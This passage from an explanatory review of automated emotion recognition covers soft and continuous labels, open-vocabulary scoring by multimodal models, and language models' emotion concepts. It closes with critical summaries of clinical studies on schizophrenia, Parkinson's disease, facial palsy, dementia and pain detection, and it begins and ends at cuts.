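$$q_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

When a model applies a sigmoid to each label separately, the outputs don't have to sum to one, so a mourner can score .9 for grief and .9 for love. A face with raw scores of 5 for happy and 5 for sad gets .99 for each, while a face with 0 for both gets .50 for each. Softmax gave both faces .49 for each label.

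*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) tested soft targets on text that annotators could label with several emotions. Counting an emotion as present if any annotator chose it gave a slightly better F1 score than using vote shares weighted by intensity (.616 against .607). The weighted shares brought the model's outputs closer to the annotators' votes, with a loss of .548 against .681. As with the Italian speech, a developer who judges systems only by their top answers will see no reason to switch to soft targets.

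### Mixtures calculated from ratings

Few face datasets keep their annotators' separate votes, so *Revisiting Emotions Representation* (February 2026) calculates mixtures from other data. It starts from AffectNet's ratings of valence and arousal and adds the estimated dominance value described earlier. It then uses a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, which gave 151 emotion terms an average and a spread on each of the three scales. The method treats each term as a bell-shaped cloud around its average. If f_k is the bell curve for emotion k, a face with ratings V, A and D gets the share

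$$p_k = \frac{f_k(V)\,f_k(A)\,f_k(D)}{\sum_j f_j(V)\,f_j(A)\,f_j(D)}$$

The method also merges terms whose clouds overlap by more than half, which leaves 13 emotions plus neutral. The list includes proud, hopeful and fatigued, so a system trained on the new labels can report states that AffectNet's annotators had no label for.

The percentages measure how close one point lies to several overlapping clouds, not how much of each emotion a feeling contains. Suppose a face lies exactly at the centre of the cloud for anger and, on one scale, half a standard deviation from the centre of an equally wide cloud for disgust. The density for disgust is then e^(−0.125), or 88 percent of the density for anger. If these are the only two emotions on the list, the result is 53 percent anger and 47 percent disgust, even if every viewer would call the face plainly angry. The calculation can also miss a real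 mixture. If annotators rated the father's valence near zero because he looked both happy and sad, the calculation uses only that rating, and he comes out close to neutral.

To check the labels, 22 people used sliders to rate the emotions in 126 of the images. Averaged over the images, their shares resembled the calculated ones, but this doesn't show that the shares matched for individual faces. They also saw more contempt and fear than the method assigned. Both emotions lie close to anger and disgust on the three scales, and the calculation tended to give all four similar shares.

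The network trained on these labels has a theory of emotion built into its loss, which adds a penalty for pairs of emotions that supposedly can't occur together:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \sum_{i<j} \sigma(W_{ij})\, p_i\, p_j$$

Here p_i and p_j are the network's outputs for two emotions, and σ(W_ij) is a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly they conflict. With a weight of 1, the penalty is .25 for an output of half happy and half sad, and .09 for an output of .9 and .1. The paper cites Russell's circumplex for the rule that nobody is happy and sad at once, although about half of people in the cinema and graduation surveys reported feeling both. The penalty raised accuracy from 31 to 42 percent and brought the outputs closer to the calculated mixtures. But those mixtures come from a single valence scale, which puts happy and sad at opposite ends and so rarely gives a face large shares of both.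 A network that avoids giving large shares to both will match these labels better whether or not the rule is true of people.

### Continuous scales

Systems that predict valence and arousal directly can report degrees of feeling, and can do so many times a second. The usual training material for video is Aff-Wild2, which *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (2026) describes as 594 videos of 584 people, with values from −1 to 1 for each of about three million frames. Researchers, including the makers of the *OpenAHBU* toolkit, score the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient:

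$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(p,g)}{\mathrm{var}(p)+\mathrm{var}(g)+(\bar{p}-\bar{g})^2}$$

Here p stands for the predictions, g for the annotations, and a bar for an average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance is the ordinary correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Unlike ordinary correlation, this score falls when the predictions rise and fall with the annotations but are consistently too high or too low. For example, the two annotators' ratings of a speaker's arousal, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from one and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 from the other, correlate perfectly, but their concordance is about .16.

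In *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026), a compact face model scored .51 for valence and .62 for arousal on Aff-Wild2, compared with .24 and .20 for the organisers' baseline. Three methods compared by Georgiou and colleagues scored .49 to .54 for valence and .60 to .62 for arousal. Systems that used only the voice had negative concordance for valence. Loudness and pitch apparently reveal how worked up someone is more readily than whether they feel good or bad.

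Dominance, which separates fear from anger, is harder still. In *E³mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected dominance ratings by showing people two videos at a time and asking about one scale. This costs about 60 percent as much as having a large panel rate every video. The best single model they tested, Qwen3-Omni, correlated with people's ratings of expressed emotion at .77 for valence and .65 for arousal, but only .53 for dominance.

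### Change instead of level

The two annotators in the example disagree about the level of arousal but agree on how fast it rose. Wu and colleagues (August 2025) included rates of change in the training target. The conventional target for each three-second window is the average of the annotators' ratings and their standard deviation, which represents disagreement. One new target is the average and spread of the annotators' rates of change, where each rate is half the difference between the next rating and the previous one. Both annotators in the example have a rate of (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15, so their disagreement is zero on this measure, compared with 0.2 at every moment on the conventional one. The other new target is how fast the group's average and spread are changing.

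Wu and colleagues tested the versions on RECOLA, which contains French conversations rated by six observers, and on GameVibe, in which viewers of video-game footage turned a mouse wheel up or down as their own engagement rose or fell. The table gives the results for the average rating. The "Direction" score measures whether the predicted and annotated lines rise and fall together.

| Data | Score | Levels | Change in the group | Change in each annotator |
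|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOLA, arousal | Concordance | .759 | .726 | .604 |
| RECOLA, arousal | Direction | .430 | .506 | .482 |
| RECOLA, valence | Concordance | .471 | .397 | .197 |
| RECOLA, valence | Direction | .130 | .219 | .221 |
| GameVibe, engagement | Concordance | .055 | .250 | .135 |
| GameVibe, engagement | Direction | .223 | .297 | .223 |

On RECOLA, the conventional version predicts levels better, and the new versions track rises and falls better. On GameVibe, the mouse wheel had no upper or lower limit, so levels meant little, and predicting change scored better on both measures. Each version predicts a different quantity, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking the test data, which inflates all of the scores.

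A system of this kind could report that a speaker had become more agitated over the past few seconds without reporting how agitated they were. The researchers acknowledge that it is poorly suited to some uses, such as spotting moments of very high arousal. It also predicts the annotators' disagreement much less accurately than their average rating. On RECOLA, the concordance for disagreement about arousal was .354 for the group version and .466 for the conventional one.

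### Free description

A multimodal language model, which takes in images, sound and text and answers in sentences, doesn't need a fixed list of emotion labels. It can describe a father as proud, wistful and trying not to cry, and point to his mouth as evidence. Researchers call this task *open-vocabulary emotion recognition*. The answers are hard to score because two correct descriptions may have no words in common.

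The main competition is the MER challenge, and Lian, Jia and colleagues describe its scoring in *MER 2026* (2026). A program reduces each emotion word in an answer to its base form and replaces synonyms with one word, so that "joyful" becomes "happy". It then uses an emotion wheel, a diagram with a few broad emotions at the centre and finer ones around the edge, to replace each word with the broad emotion it belongs to. The program compares the resulting set with the reference set and calculates an F-score. It does this with five different wheels and averages the scores because, as *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) explains, researchers disagree about which wheel is right.

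This scoring rewards a system for reporting mixtures. If the reference is "happy, sad" and the model answers only "happy", it scores .67 because its answer is correct but includes half of the emotions. The scoring gives much less weight to finer distinctions between emotion words. On a wheel that places both "annoyed" and "furious" under anger, a model that describes a furious man as annoyed gets full marks.

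The reference words are not entirely free either. For the 1,000 new test clips of 2026, the organisers merged the words that the best systems had proposed the year before. Three annotators per clip then chose among them, and only words chosen by at least two were kept. An emotion that none of those systems had proposed therefore had little chance of entering the reference.

On that test, general models without extra training scored between 31 and 47 percent. AffectGPT, a model built for emotion, reached about 60 percent, whether Lian and colleagues trained it on 1,532 clips labelled by people or 31,327 labelled automatically. Gao and colleagues ran 16 models on their own set of 2,524 videos, which separates the emotions a person in the video expresses from those a scene evokes in its viewers. GPT-5.4 scored highest by the same wheel method, with 58 percent for expressed emotion and 68 percent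 for evoked emotion. GPT-5.4 had drafted the emotion lists that people then checked, which may have raised its scores. AffectGPT scored 37 and 36 percent. It received the video without sound, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some of its skill is specific to the MER data.

Gao and colleagues criticize the wheel method because it penalizes mistaking joy for anger as much as mistaking it for surprise. They instead look up each word's valence, arousal and dominance in a dictionary of ratings and give partial credit for near misses. Both methods score a free answer by converting it into a short list of emotions or a point on three scales, the systems that free answers were supposed to replace.

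People can judge whole descriptions directly, but they don't find it easy. For another part of the MER challenge, three annotators per clip chose the better of two descriptions of a person's emotion, and they reached a consensus on 380 of 1,000 clips.

### Emotion concepts in language models

Even without a fixed list of labels, a model can only describe people with the concepts it has. *Too Categorical to be Human* compares those concepts with people's. The researchers wrote and checked 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, and every question named the emotion, as in "you felt guilt". Seventy-two Americans and eight language models rated the scenarios as if they were in them, using 17 scales such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. The ratings make each scenario a point in a 17-dimensional space and each emotion a cloud of points.

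Every model's ratings formed tighter clouds, further apart, than the human ratings did. A simple classifier that inferred the emotion from the ratings scored .26 on people's answers and between .63 and .80 on the models'. Guessing would score about .07, so the human answers contain categories, but blurred ones. Different models also agreed with one another more closely than random groups of people did. When asked which scales best separate two emotions, the models gave answers that partly matched their own ratings, while people's answers were almost unrelated to their own ratings.

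Some of the spread in the human ratings must be noise, because fewer than four people rated each scenario on average, and different people rated different scenarios. The paper reports that the findings hold after controlling for this. They also held when the researchers removed the emotion word from the prompt or told the models to answer as people of various nationalities. Giving the models personality descriptions made their answers more spread out, but the descriptions with the largest effect also moved the answers away from what people report. In one family of models with published training stages, the answers were narrowly spread from the start, which suggests that the cause is the text the models learn from, not later training in how to answer.

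All of this concerns written scenarios, so it doesn't show how a model reads a face. But it does mean that free text avoids the problems of fixed categories less than it seems to. People's guilt varies from case to case roughly as Barrett expects, while guilt as the models represent it is closer to the textbook type she rejects. When a model writes "he feels guilty", the word may therefore have a more uniform meaning than it would if the man used it himself.

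### What each camp would still object to

Barrett's objection applies to continuous scales as well as to labels, since a valence score is as wrong about the angry employee's smile as a label is. Stratton and Hand, in *Bridging the Gap Between Automated and Human Facial Emotion Perception*, pair lists of emotions with basic emotion theory and scales with constructed emotion. This is a common way to explain the choice between lists and scales to engineers, but it misleadingly suggests that scales avoid the objection.

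Supporters of categories gain more from these alternatives. Keltner and Cordaro accept that expressions vary around a prototype, Izard thought that emotions blend, and Cowen's 27 varieties of emotion have gradual boundaries. Scoring each emotion on a long list separately would fit all three views better than a softmax over seven emotions. These researchers would object to systems that report only valence and arousal, because those scales place fear next to anger, and to any system that still works from single frames of a face.

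For a constructionist, a more detailed answer about what emotion a face shows is not much of an improvement. Stratton and Hand reproduce a well-known photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams. Her face alone could show anger or pain, but the whole picture shows triumph. Soft labels for the cropped face would record that viewers disagreed, but adding more viewers would not reveal that she had won.

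Two of the datasets above do go beyond observers' judgements. GameVibe records the viewers' own engagement. In a new part of the MER challenge, 30 people used a joystick to report their valence and arousal while sensors recorded their brain activity, so a system can learn to track felt emotion as it changes. But they all watched the same 15 clips, so a system might do well partly by recognising which clip was playing.

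With language models, users can also supply the missing context by typing it in. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) tested one small piece of context, the age of the person whose feelings the model must predict. They asked 17 models how pleasant 900 photographs were, first with no age given and then from the viewpoint of a young, middle-aged or older adult, and compared the answers with the ratings of 822 people. Without an age, the models' answers correlated closely with the average human rating (median r = .89).

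On average, 16 of the 17 models rated the photographs as less pleasant for an older viewer than for a young one. Their descriptions for the older viewer mentioned memories in 32 percent of cases, up from 4 percent, and vulnerability about twice as often. Older people's actual ratings didn't follow this pattern. After the researchers adjusted for how pleasant each picture was in general, the age differences the models predicted correlated with the real ones at between −.03 and .09, when noise in the human data would have allowed about .60. The models and people differed most on 54 pleasant but sensitive pictures, mostly nudes and erotic scenes. The models lowered their ratings for an older viewer by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, whereas people of 60 and over rated the pictures 0.44 points higher than young people did. Every model got the direction of the human difference wrong, though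 its size is uncertain because only 25 raters were that old.

The models changed their answers when given an age, but the change came from a shared stereotype of old age. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna Pro not to rely on stereotypes did not help, nor did having it criticise and revise its drafts. Showing it how people of different ages had rated other pictures did help. It then predicted the direction of the age difference correctly 85 percent of the time on 600 new photographs. A simple rule that used only each picture's average pleasantness, and no model, was right 94 percent of the time.

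## What studies of patients have found

In a mental status examination, the set of observations a psychiatrist makes during an interview, *mood* is the patient's lasting inner state and *affect* is the emotion that others can observe. Psychiatrists describe affect as flat, blunted, labile or incongruent, and clinicians of all kinds look for anxiety and pain. The seven classes of a standard emotion classifier include none of these terms.

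| What the clinician looks for | Meaning | What a seven-class system might return |
|---|---|---|
| Blunted or flat affect | Markedly reduced expression, or almost none | Neutral |
| Labile affect | Expression that changes abruptly | A run of different labels, if it scores every frame |
| Incongruent affect | Expression that does not fit the topic | The label for the face, without the topic |
| Anxiety | Worry and tension | Perhaps fear, perhaps neutral |
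| Pain | Lowered brows, tightened eyelids, wrinkled nose | Perhaps anger or disgust |

Most clinical terms for affect don't name an emotion. Blunted affect refers to how little a face moves, and labile affect to how fast its expression changes. Nobody can identify incongruent affect from the face alone, because it depends on what the patient is talking about. If a patient laughs while describing a funeral, a classifier that returns "happy" may label the expression correctly and still miss the symptom.

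### Five psychiatrists and their labels

A developer could train software on the clinical terms instead, but clinicians would have to supply the labels. Barzilay, Israel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Affect Classification in Mental Status Examination Using Machine Learning*, tested how consistent such labels are. They filmed seven- to ten-minute interviews with 25 men who had schizophrenia and were in an Israeli psychiatric hospital. Some of the questions asked about a recent sad event and a recent pleasing event. Five senior psychiatrists, each with at least ten years' experience, then rated the quality of affect in the films (low, normal or manic), its range (full, restricted, blunted or flat) and its subtype, from a textbook list that includes "anxious", "suspicious" and "stupid".

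On average, two psychiatrists gave the same quality to 54 percent of the patients, the same range to 43 percent and the same subtype to 25 percent. Psychiatrists 3 and 5 did not give any patient the same subtype. Agreement on range was not far above chance. If the five had used each word as often as they did, but at random, pairs would have agreed about 32 percent of the time, so kappa is roughly .16.

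The highest agreement in the study means little. Psychiatrists 1 and 5 agreed on quality for 92 percent of the patients, but Psychiatrist 1 rated every patient normal, so the figure is just the share that Psychiatrist 5 also rated normal. Psychiatrist 3 rated more than half of the same men low. The researchers had chosen patients with schizophrenia partly because restricted affect is common among them, and they had expected the raters to be consistent.

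The software scored every frame for the six basic emotions and a neutral expression. It also counted how often the top-scoring expression changed, and used variation in the face's brightness as a rough measure of movement. For each patient, a classifier trained on all the other patients predicted each psychiatrist's ratings from these features. The table compares its predictions of range with those of a rule that always gives the psychiatrist's most common answer.

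| Psychiatrist | Most common answer | Always giving that answer | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunted | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | Blunted | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | Restricted | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | Restricted | 50% | 71% |
| 5 | Blunted | 54% | 71% |

The software beat the rule for all five psychiatrists. However, each patient counts for about four percentage points, so the gain for Psychiatrists 2 and 3 amounts to two patients. On quality, the software did no better for Psychiatrist 5 than always answering "normal".

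The accuracies overstate the value of predicting these labels, because the software learned five people's habits rather than a common standard. Psychiatrists 4 and 5 agreed on range for only 29 percent of the patients. A program that matches Psychiatrist 4 on 71 percent of patients can therefore match Psychiatrist 5 on at most 58 percent, which is the 29 percent on which the two psychiatrists agree plus the 29 percent on which the program differs from Psychiatrist 4.

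Software gives the same answer every time it analyses the same film, which would help a hospital compare a patient's affect in March and in June. Barzilay and colleagues hope that such a tool would make examinations more consistent. It might if everyone adopted one psychiatrist's ratings as the standard, but the study gives no reason to prefer any of the five psychiatrists. Choosing one would take evidence other than the ratings, such as a standard symptom scale or a record of who later relapsed. The researchers list the lack of symptom scales as a limitation.

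### Neutral faces in schizophrenia and autism

Blunted affect is the clinical term that a seven-class system handles best, because a blunted face looks roughly like its "neutral" class. Ivančík, Čavojská and colleagues (2026) used the class this way in *Facial expressions and emotional experience during social interaction in autism and schizophrenia*, a study of 38 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 16 autistic adults and 39 neurotypical adults. Each participant spent three minutes getting to know a research assistant as if they had just met on a language course, then rated their own positive and negative feelings. FaceReader 9.1, a commercial program that scores the six basic emotions and neutral, analysed recordings of the conversations.

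On a scale from 0 to 1, the neutral score averaged .61 in the schizophrenia group, .46 in the neurotypical group and .49 in the autism group. Only the difference between the schizophrenia and neurotypical groups was statistically significant. Those two groups' scores still overlap a good deal. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person with schizophrenia would score higher than a randomly chosen neurotypical person about 69 percent of the time.

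The faces in the schizophrenia and autism groups did not differ significantly. Clinicians would probably most want help distinguishing these two conditions, because they can look alike in adults and a wrong diagnosis may expose an autistic person to antipsychotic drugs and their side effects for no benefit.

The neurotypical group reported the most positive feeling, with an average score of 16.8, against 14.8 in the schizophrenia group and 13.6 in the autism group. Only the difference between the neurotypical and autism groups was statistically significant. In the schizophrenia group, the researchers found no link between facial expressions and reported feelings. In the autism group, people who reported more positive feeling had more pleasant expressions (a correlation of .52) and more intense ones (.50). The researchers suggest that facial expressions are disconnected from feelings in schizophrenia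 but match them more closely in autism.

The sample is too small to establish that contrast. With 16 people, a correlation of .52 is compatible with a true value from about zero to .8. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and did not correct the p-values, .037 and .049, for the number of tests. In the schizophrenia group, the published statistics imply that only about 31 people had usable facial data. If the true correlation were .30, the average among healthy adults, a study of that size would fail to detect it more than 60% of the time. The article also reports no correlations for the neurotypical group, so it provides no baseline for judging whether the link in schizophrenia is weak.

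In 1993 the psychologist Ann Kring and her colleagues concluded from laboratory work that flat affect in schizophrenia does not reflect a diminished experience of emotion. In Ivančík's study, a widely used program detected flat affect during an ordinary conversation. The researchers did not adjust for medication, which may have contributed to the flatness. The assistants also knew each participant's diagnosis, which may have affected how they behaved.

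### Smiles in people at risk of psychosis

Clinicians can also misread a smile. Bertrand, Pokorny and colleagues (2026), in *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms*, studied 41 healthy controls and 101 people at clinical high risk of psychosis, who have early warning symptoms but have never had a psychotic disorder. FaceReader 9.0 analysed the first ten minutes of a video-call interview, which covered background questions.

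The researchers expected fewer happy expressions in the high-risk group but did not find them. Of nine facial measures, only disgust differed between the groups, and after adjustment for sex, age and medication, that difference was no longer significant when corrected for multiple tests. The researchers doubt that people in the high-risk group felt disgust while talking about their backgrounds, and suggest that the score reflects a more general change in how emotion appears on the face.

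Within the high-risk group, people whose faces looked happier had worse ratings for motivation and pleasure, which clinicians use to record how much someone has lost interest in things and stopped seeking them out. The correlation was .21, so the two measures share about 4 percent of their variance. The researchers tested 24 correlations of this kind, and about one would be expected to have a p-value below .05 by chance. Three did, but none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

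In a further analysis, the researchers predicted the motivation rating from each person's sex, age and reactions to emotional pictures, then added the happy expression score, which explained another 8.9 percent of the variance. This result did remain significant after correction for testing three outcomes (p = .024). But they had chosen happy expression because, of three facial measures, it had correlated most strongly with the rating in the same people. The correction did not account for that choice, so the p-value is too low.

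If the link is real, politeness is the most likely explanation. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a happy face in an interview may be learned social behaviour, much as Fridlund would expect. Their data fit this idea because between 11 and 21 percent of the variation in the happy, surprised, neutral and valence scores was associated with who conducted the interview, though some of this could be because different interviewers saw different people. The study found almost no relationship between people's faces in the interview and the feelings they reported about the pictures, but it measured the two on separate tasks, so a weak relationship was likely in anyone.

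### Measuring movement without naming an emotion

Researchers can measure blunted affect without software that names emotions. In *Dimensional Information-Theoretic Measurement of Facial Emotion Expressions in Schizophrenia*, Hamm, Pinkham and colleagues (2014) studied 28 outpatients with schizophrenia and 26 controls. Each participant described times they had felt happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The researchers later told these stories back to them and filmed their faces for about two minutes per emotion. Software then measured the strength of 15 action units in every frame.

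The researchers calculated two quantities from these measurements. If X is the emotion of the story and Y is the pattern of facial movement, then

$$\text{ambiguity} = H(Y \mid X), \qquad \text{distinctiveness} = I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

H is entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for annotators' votes. Ambiguity is how much the face varies during stories about one emotion. Distinctiveness is how much an observer could learn about the story's emotion from the face. Three invented people, each of whom hears one happy and one sad story, show how the two can separate:

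| Person | Face during the happy story | Face during the sad story | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smiles throughout | Frowns throughout | 0 | 1 bit |
| B | Half smiling, half frowning | Half smiling, half frowning | 1 bit | 0 |
| C | Does not move | Does not move | 0 | 0 |

C has flat affect, while B's face moves a lot, but nobody could tell from it which story B was hearing. On average, the patients scored 0.93 standard deviations higher than the controls on ambiguity and 0.83 lower on distinctiveness, so as a group they were more like B than C. A neutral score would not have shown this. An observer who rated the same videos broadly agreed with the software, with correlations of .71 for ambiguity and .60 for distinctiveness.

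The method takes the emotion from the story, so it assumes that hearing the story brought the feeling back. Side effects are a less likely explanation for the result because Hamm and colleagues excluded patients with marked drug-induced stiffness, tremor or involuntary facial movements, although every patient was taking antipsychotics.

Ambiguity and distinctiveness don't depend on the order in which movements occur. A giggle and a fixed grin use much the same muscles but differ in timing. *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions* (Jeganathan, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) modelled the timing of facial movements in 38 controls and 30 people with melancholic depression, a severe form that slows movement and removes pleasure. The participants watched a stand-up comedian, a sad film clip and a German weather report whose presenter cannot stop laughing. Software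 measured their action units, and the researchers separated slow movements from fast ones, up to five cycles a second.

The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a face is always in one of a few states and estimates how likely it is to move from each state to each of the others. The model received no emotion labels. One of its states looked like smiling, and another, with the same muscles moving quickly, looked like giggling. The categories also depended partly on the researchers' choices. The fit kept improving even beyond 30 states, so they settled on eight, as earlier work had done, and named the states themselves.

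During the comedy, the patients smiled less and lowered their brows more, and on both measures their faces resembled the controls' faces during the sad film. In the model, patients were also less likely to go from smiling to giggling and, when they did giggle, more likely to move into a state in which the face went slack. A single "happy" score for the clip would be lower for the patients, but it wouldn't show whether they started laughing less often or stopped sooner.

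A classifier that used each person's average action units told patients from controls with 63 percent accuracy, which rose to 71 percent when it also used the speed of movement. Always answering "control" would have been right about 56 percent of the time. Jeganathan and colleagues left out four patients and one control because each had at least one action unit that never registered any movement, and the method can't process a constant zero. They acknowledge that these people may have had the most impaired expression.

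In *Utilizing computer vision for facial behavior analysis in schizophrenia studies*, Jiang, Luskus and colleagues (2022) found 17 studies from 2007 to 2021, averaging 38 participants, and judged that most reported their methods poorly. The larger studies mostly used action units to predict clinicians' symptom scores. In a 2018 study of 91 patients, the predictions were off by less than one level on average. A 2019 follow-up compared films of 74 patients before and after treatment to judge whether their symptoms had improved. Its accuracy was about .7 but its F1 score was only about .4, which usually means a program does well on the common outcome and badly on the rare one. Bertrand and colleagues cite newer projects, including a 2024 framework by Hall and colleagues for analysing how expressions change over time in psychotic disorders, and an international effort to predict psychosis from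 language, voice and face together.

### When the disease changes the face

A face can also look neutral because the muscles don't move properly. Most people with Parkinson's disease develop *hypomimia*, reduced facial movement that gives them a "masked" look. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* (2026) reports that it affects up to 92 percent of patients. *Motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease* (2025) reports that patients often struggle to produce expressions that match what they feel, and that the expressions they do make come late.

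Software detects these changes fairly well. In one study that *Digital Technologies* describes, a program correctly distinguished people with Parkinson's from healthy people 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for experts who rated hypomimia. A more recent program reached 87.9 percent, and 80.3 and 85.3 percent on two other groups of people. In *Changes in facial expressions can distinguish Parkinson's disease via Bayesian inference* (Mouse, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the emotion recognition program FaceReader helped distinguish 18 patients from 18 controls during speech exercises that were not meant to evoke emotion.

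*Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia* (2026) notes that in people with a particular sleep disorder, hypomimia (reduced facial expression) can appear up to ten years before diagnosis. This is useful to a neurologist but a problem for others who use an emotion recognition program, because someone could have unusually neutral scores for years without anyone suspecting the cause.

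The problem is easier to see in facial palsy, in which part of the face is weak or paralysed, because surgeons can partly repair the palsy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Facial Palsy* (Elsherbini, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 15 patients who received a transplanted muscle. Before surgery, FaceReader scored their posed smiles as 13 percent "happy" and 57 percent "neutral". Afterwards it scored them as 42 percent "happy", compared with 53 percent for healthy people. The patients were trying to smile both times, so the increase came from the new muscle.

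Another study in the review used funny videos to provoke spontaneous smiles in 39 patients and nine healthy people. Software gave the healthy group a median of 100 for joy and 0 for negative emotion. Patients whose new muscle took its signal from the facial nerve on the healthy side scored 82 and 0. Those whose muscle used only a chewing nerve scored 0 and 48. The review says the first kind of surgery produced "the highest degree of spontaneous joy", but the surgery changes which nerve drives the smile, and there is no obvious reason why it would change how funny patients find the videos.

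The score can also stay the same while the patient gets better. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients* (Müller, Zeier and colleagues, 2025) reports on 11 people given botulinum toxin for facial muscles that had become overactive after palsy. Three weeks later, their faces moved more symmetrically and they reported better social well-being, but none of FaceReader's emotion scores had changed significantly. The researchers point out that the program calculates emotions from muscle activity, which the toxin reduces. With so few patients and no control group, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

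In dementia, the face may change because the person responds less to what is happening. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment* (2026) found that the expressions of cognitively impaired older people matched the situation less well, and suggests that apathy may be part of the reason. *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia* (2025) describes a system that detects dementia from action units, eight emotion categories, valence and arousal, and general facial features. It was 86.2 percent accurate on a selected part of one dataset. Another system in the article used face and speech to tell mild cognitive impairment from dementia. It was right 76 percent of the time, and 88 percent when the researchers left out people with depression or anxiety. Many older patients have both dementia and depression,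 so the lower figure is closer to what a memory clinic could expect.

### Pain in patients who cannot report it

Automated face reading could be most useful for people who can't say that they are in pain. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia project intended for infants, people with dementia and patients with breathing tubes. The project has not yet tested its software in clinics.

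Pain also has a better-defined facial pattern than most emotions. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* (2026) lists the action units that decades of research have tied to it, and the Prkachin–Solomon index combines their intensities:

$$\text{pain} = \text{AU}_4 + \max(\text{AU}_6, \text{AU}_7) + \max(\text{AU}_9, \text{AU}_{10}) + \text{AU}_{43}$$

One pain scale adds the scores for four facial signs: a lowered brow, raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes. Coders score the first three from 0 to 5 and the last as 0 or 1, so the maximum is 16. Software can find information in these movements that people miss. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers underwent a painful cold test or faked the pain. A program told real pain from faked pain 85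 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for trained observers.

The accepted standard for pain is the patient's own report, so researchers can test pain-recognition software against that standard only in patients who can report their pain. For other patients, they have to compare the software's output with observers' judgments.

In *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026) followed 50 fully conscious patients in a recovery room in Iran, who rated their own pain from 0 to 10 five times in the half hour after surgery. The system calculated a pain score from weighted facial movements, then adjusted it with a seven-class emotion classifier that was right 56 percent of the time. It multiplied the score by 1.3 if the classifier returned "angry", by 1.2 for "sad" and by 0.7 for "happy". If a patient in pain smiled politely at a nurse and the classifier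 returned "happy", the score would fall by 30 percent before smoothing.

The system's scores correlated with the patients' ratings at .74, but the passage of time could account for much of this, since the average rating fell from 6.1 to 2.8 over the half hour. A program that ignored the face and gave every patient the average rating for each minute would have reached a correlation of about .70, judging by the averages and spreads in the article.

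Tarkhan and colleagues report that the system detected 44 percent of severe pain in a study that excluded patients who needed opioids in the recovery room. They describe the system as a supplementary tool. They also cite a cautionary result from another 2026 system, EDi Pain, whose estimates correlated with pain scores at .63 on a standard research dataset but at .22 among 931 emergency department patients.

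For *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made 251 one-minute recordings of 61 intensive care patients in Beijing. Their best model used six facial action units and distinguished severe pain from no pain with about 85 percent accuracy, and mild pain from no pain with about 71 percent. Always answering "no pain" would have scored about 56 percent on either task. A nurse and a doctor labeled the recordings using a scale that includes facial expression, so the labels depended partly on the same facial evidence the model used. The article opens with patients who are too ill to report pain, but the study excluded anyone who could not report it, along with anyone who had dementia, delirium or a breathing tube.

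In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested PainChek, a phone and tablet app that regulators in several countries have cleared for clinical use. They studied 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals, 62 of whom could not consent to the study for themselves. The app scans the face for three seconds and looks for nine signs of pain. A member of staff then answers 33 questions about voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. Each sign present, whether found by the app or the staff member, adds one point. A total of up to 6 points means no pain, 7 to 11 mild, 12 to 15 moderate and 16 or more severe.

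When two people used PainChek on the same patient, their totals were similar, with correlations of .71 at rest and .82 after the patient had moved. PainChek totals also correlated with those from an established observer scale for pain in dementia, at .53 at rest and .79 after movement, though these correlations were probably higher because the same person filled in both. The two tools still had different thresholds for pain. At rest, the established scale found pain in 40 percent of the patients, whereas 14 percent of PainChek assessments were above "none".

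Sampson and colleagues do not report how well the facial scan performs by itself. A patient with all nine facial signs and no others would score 9, which counts as mild pain, so any higher rating depends on what the person holding the tablet enters.

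## How to read an emotion score about a patient

A general emotion classifier gives a clinician much less information than PainChek does. It might show only "sad, 0.81" beside a video of an interview. The clinician could take that to mean that observers would call the face sad, that the face made certain movements, that the patient feels sad, or that the patient is depressed. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

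### Four claims in one score

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Observers would call this face sad | Votes from several people who have judged faces of similar patients |
| The face made certain movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows | Action units recorded by a trained FACS coder |
| The patient feels sad | The patient's own account of that moment |
| The patient is depressed | A clinical interview that covers weeks of symptoms |

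Most classifiers learn from observers' labels, so the output comes closest to supporting the claim that observers would call the face sad. Even then, 0.81 need not be the probability that they would, because the score depends on how common sad faces were in the training data. Suppose a developer trained the classifier on equal numbers of faces from seven classes, and that observers call 81 percent of the faces with this score sad when the faces come from the same mix. In a clinic where observers would call only 5 percent of faces sad, the odds change with the base rate:

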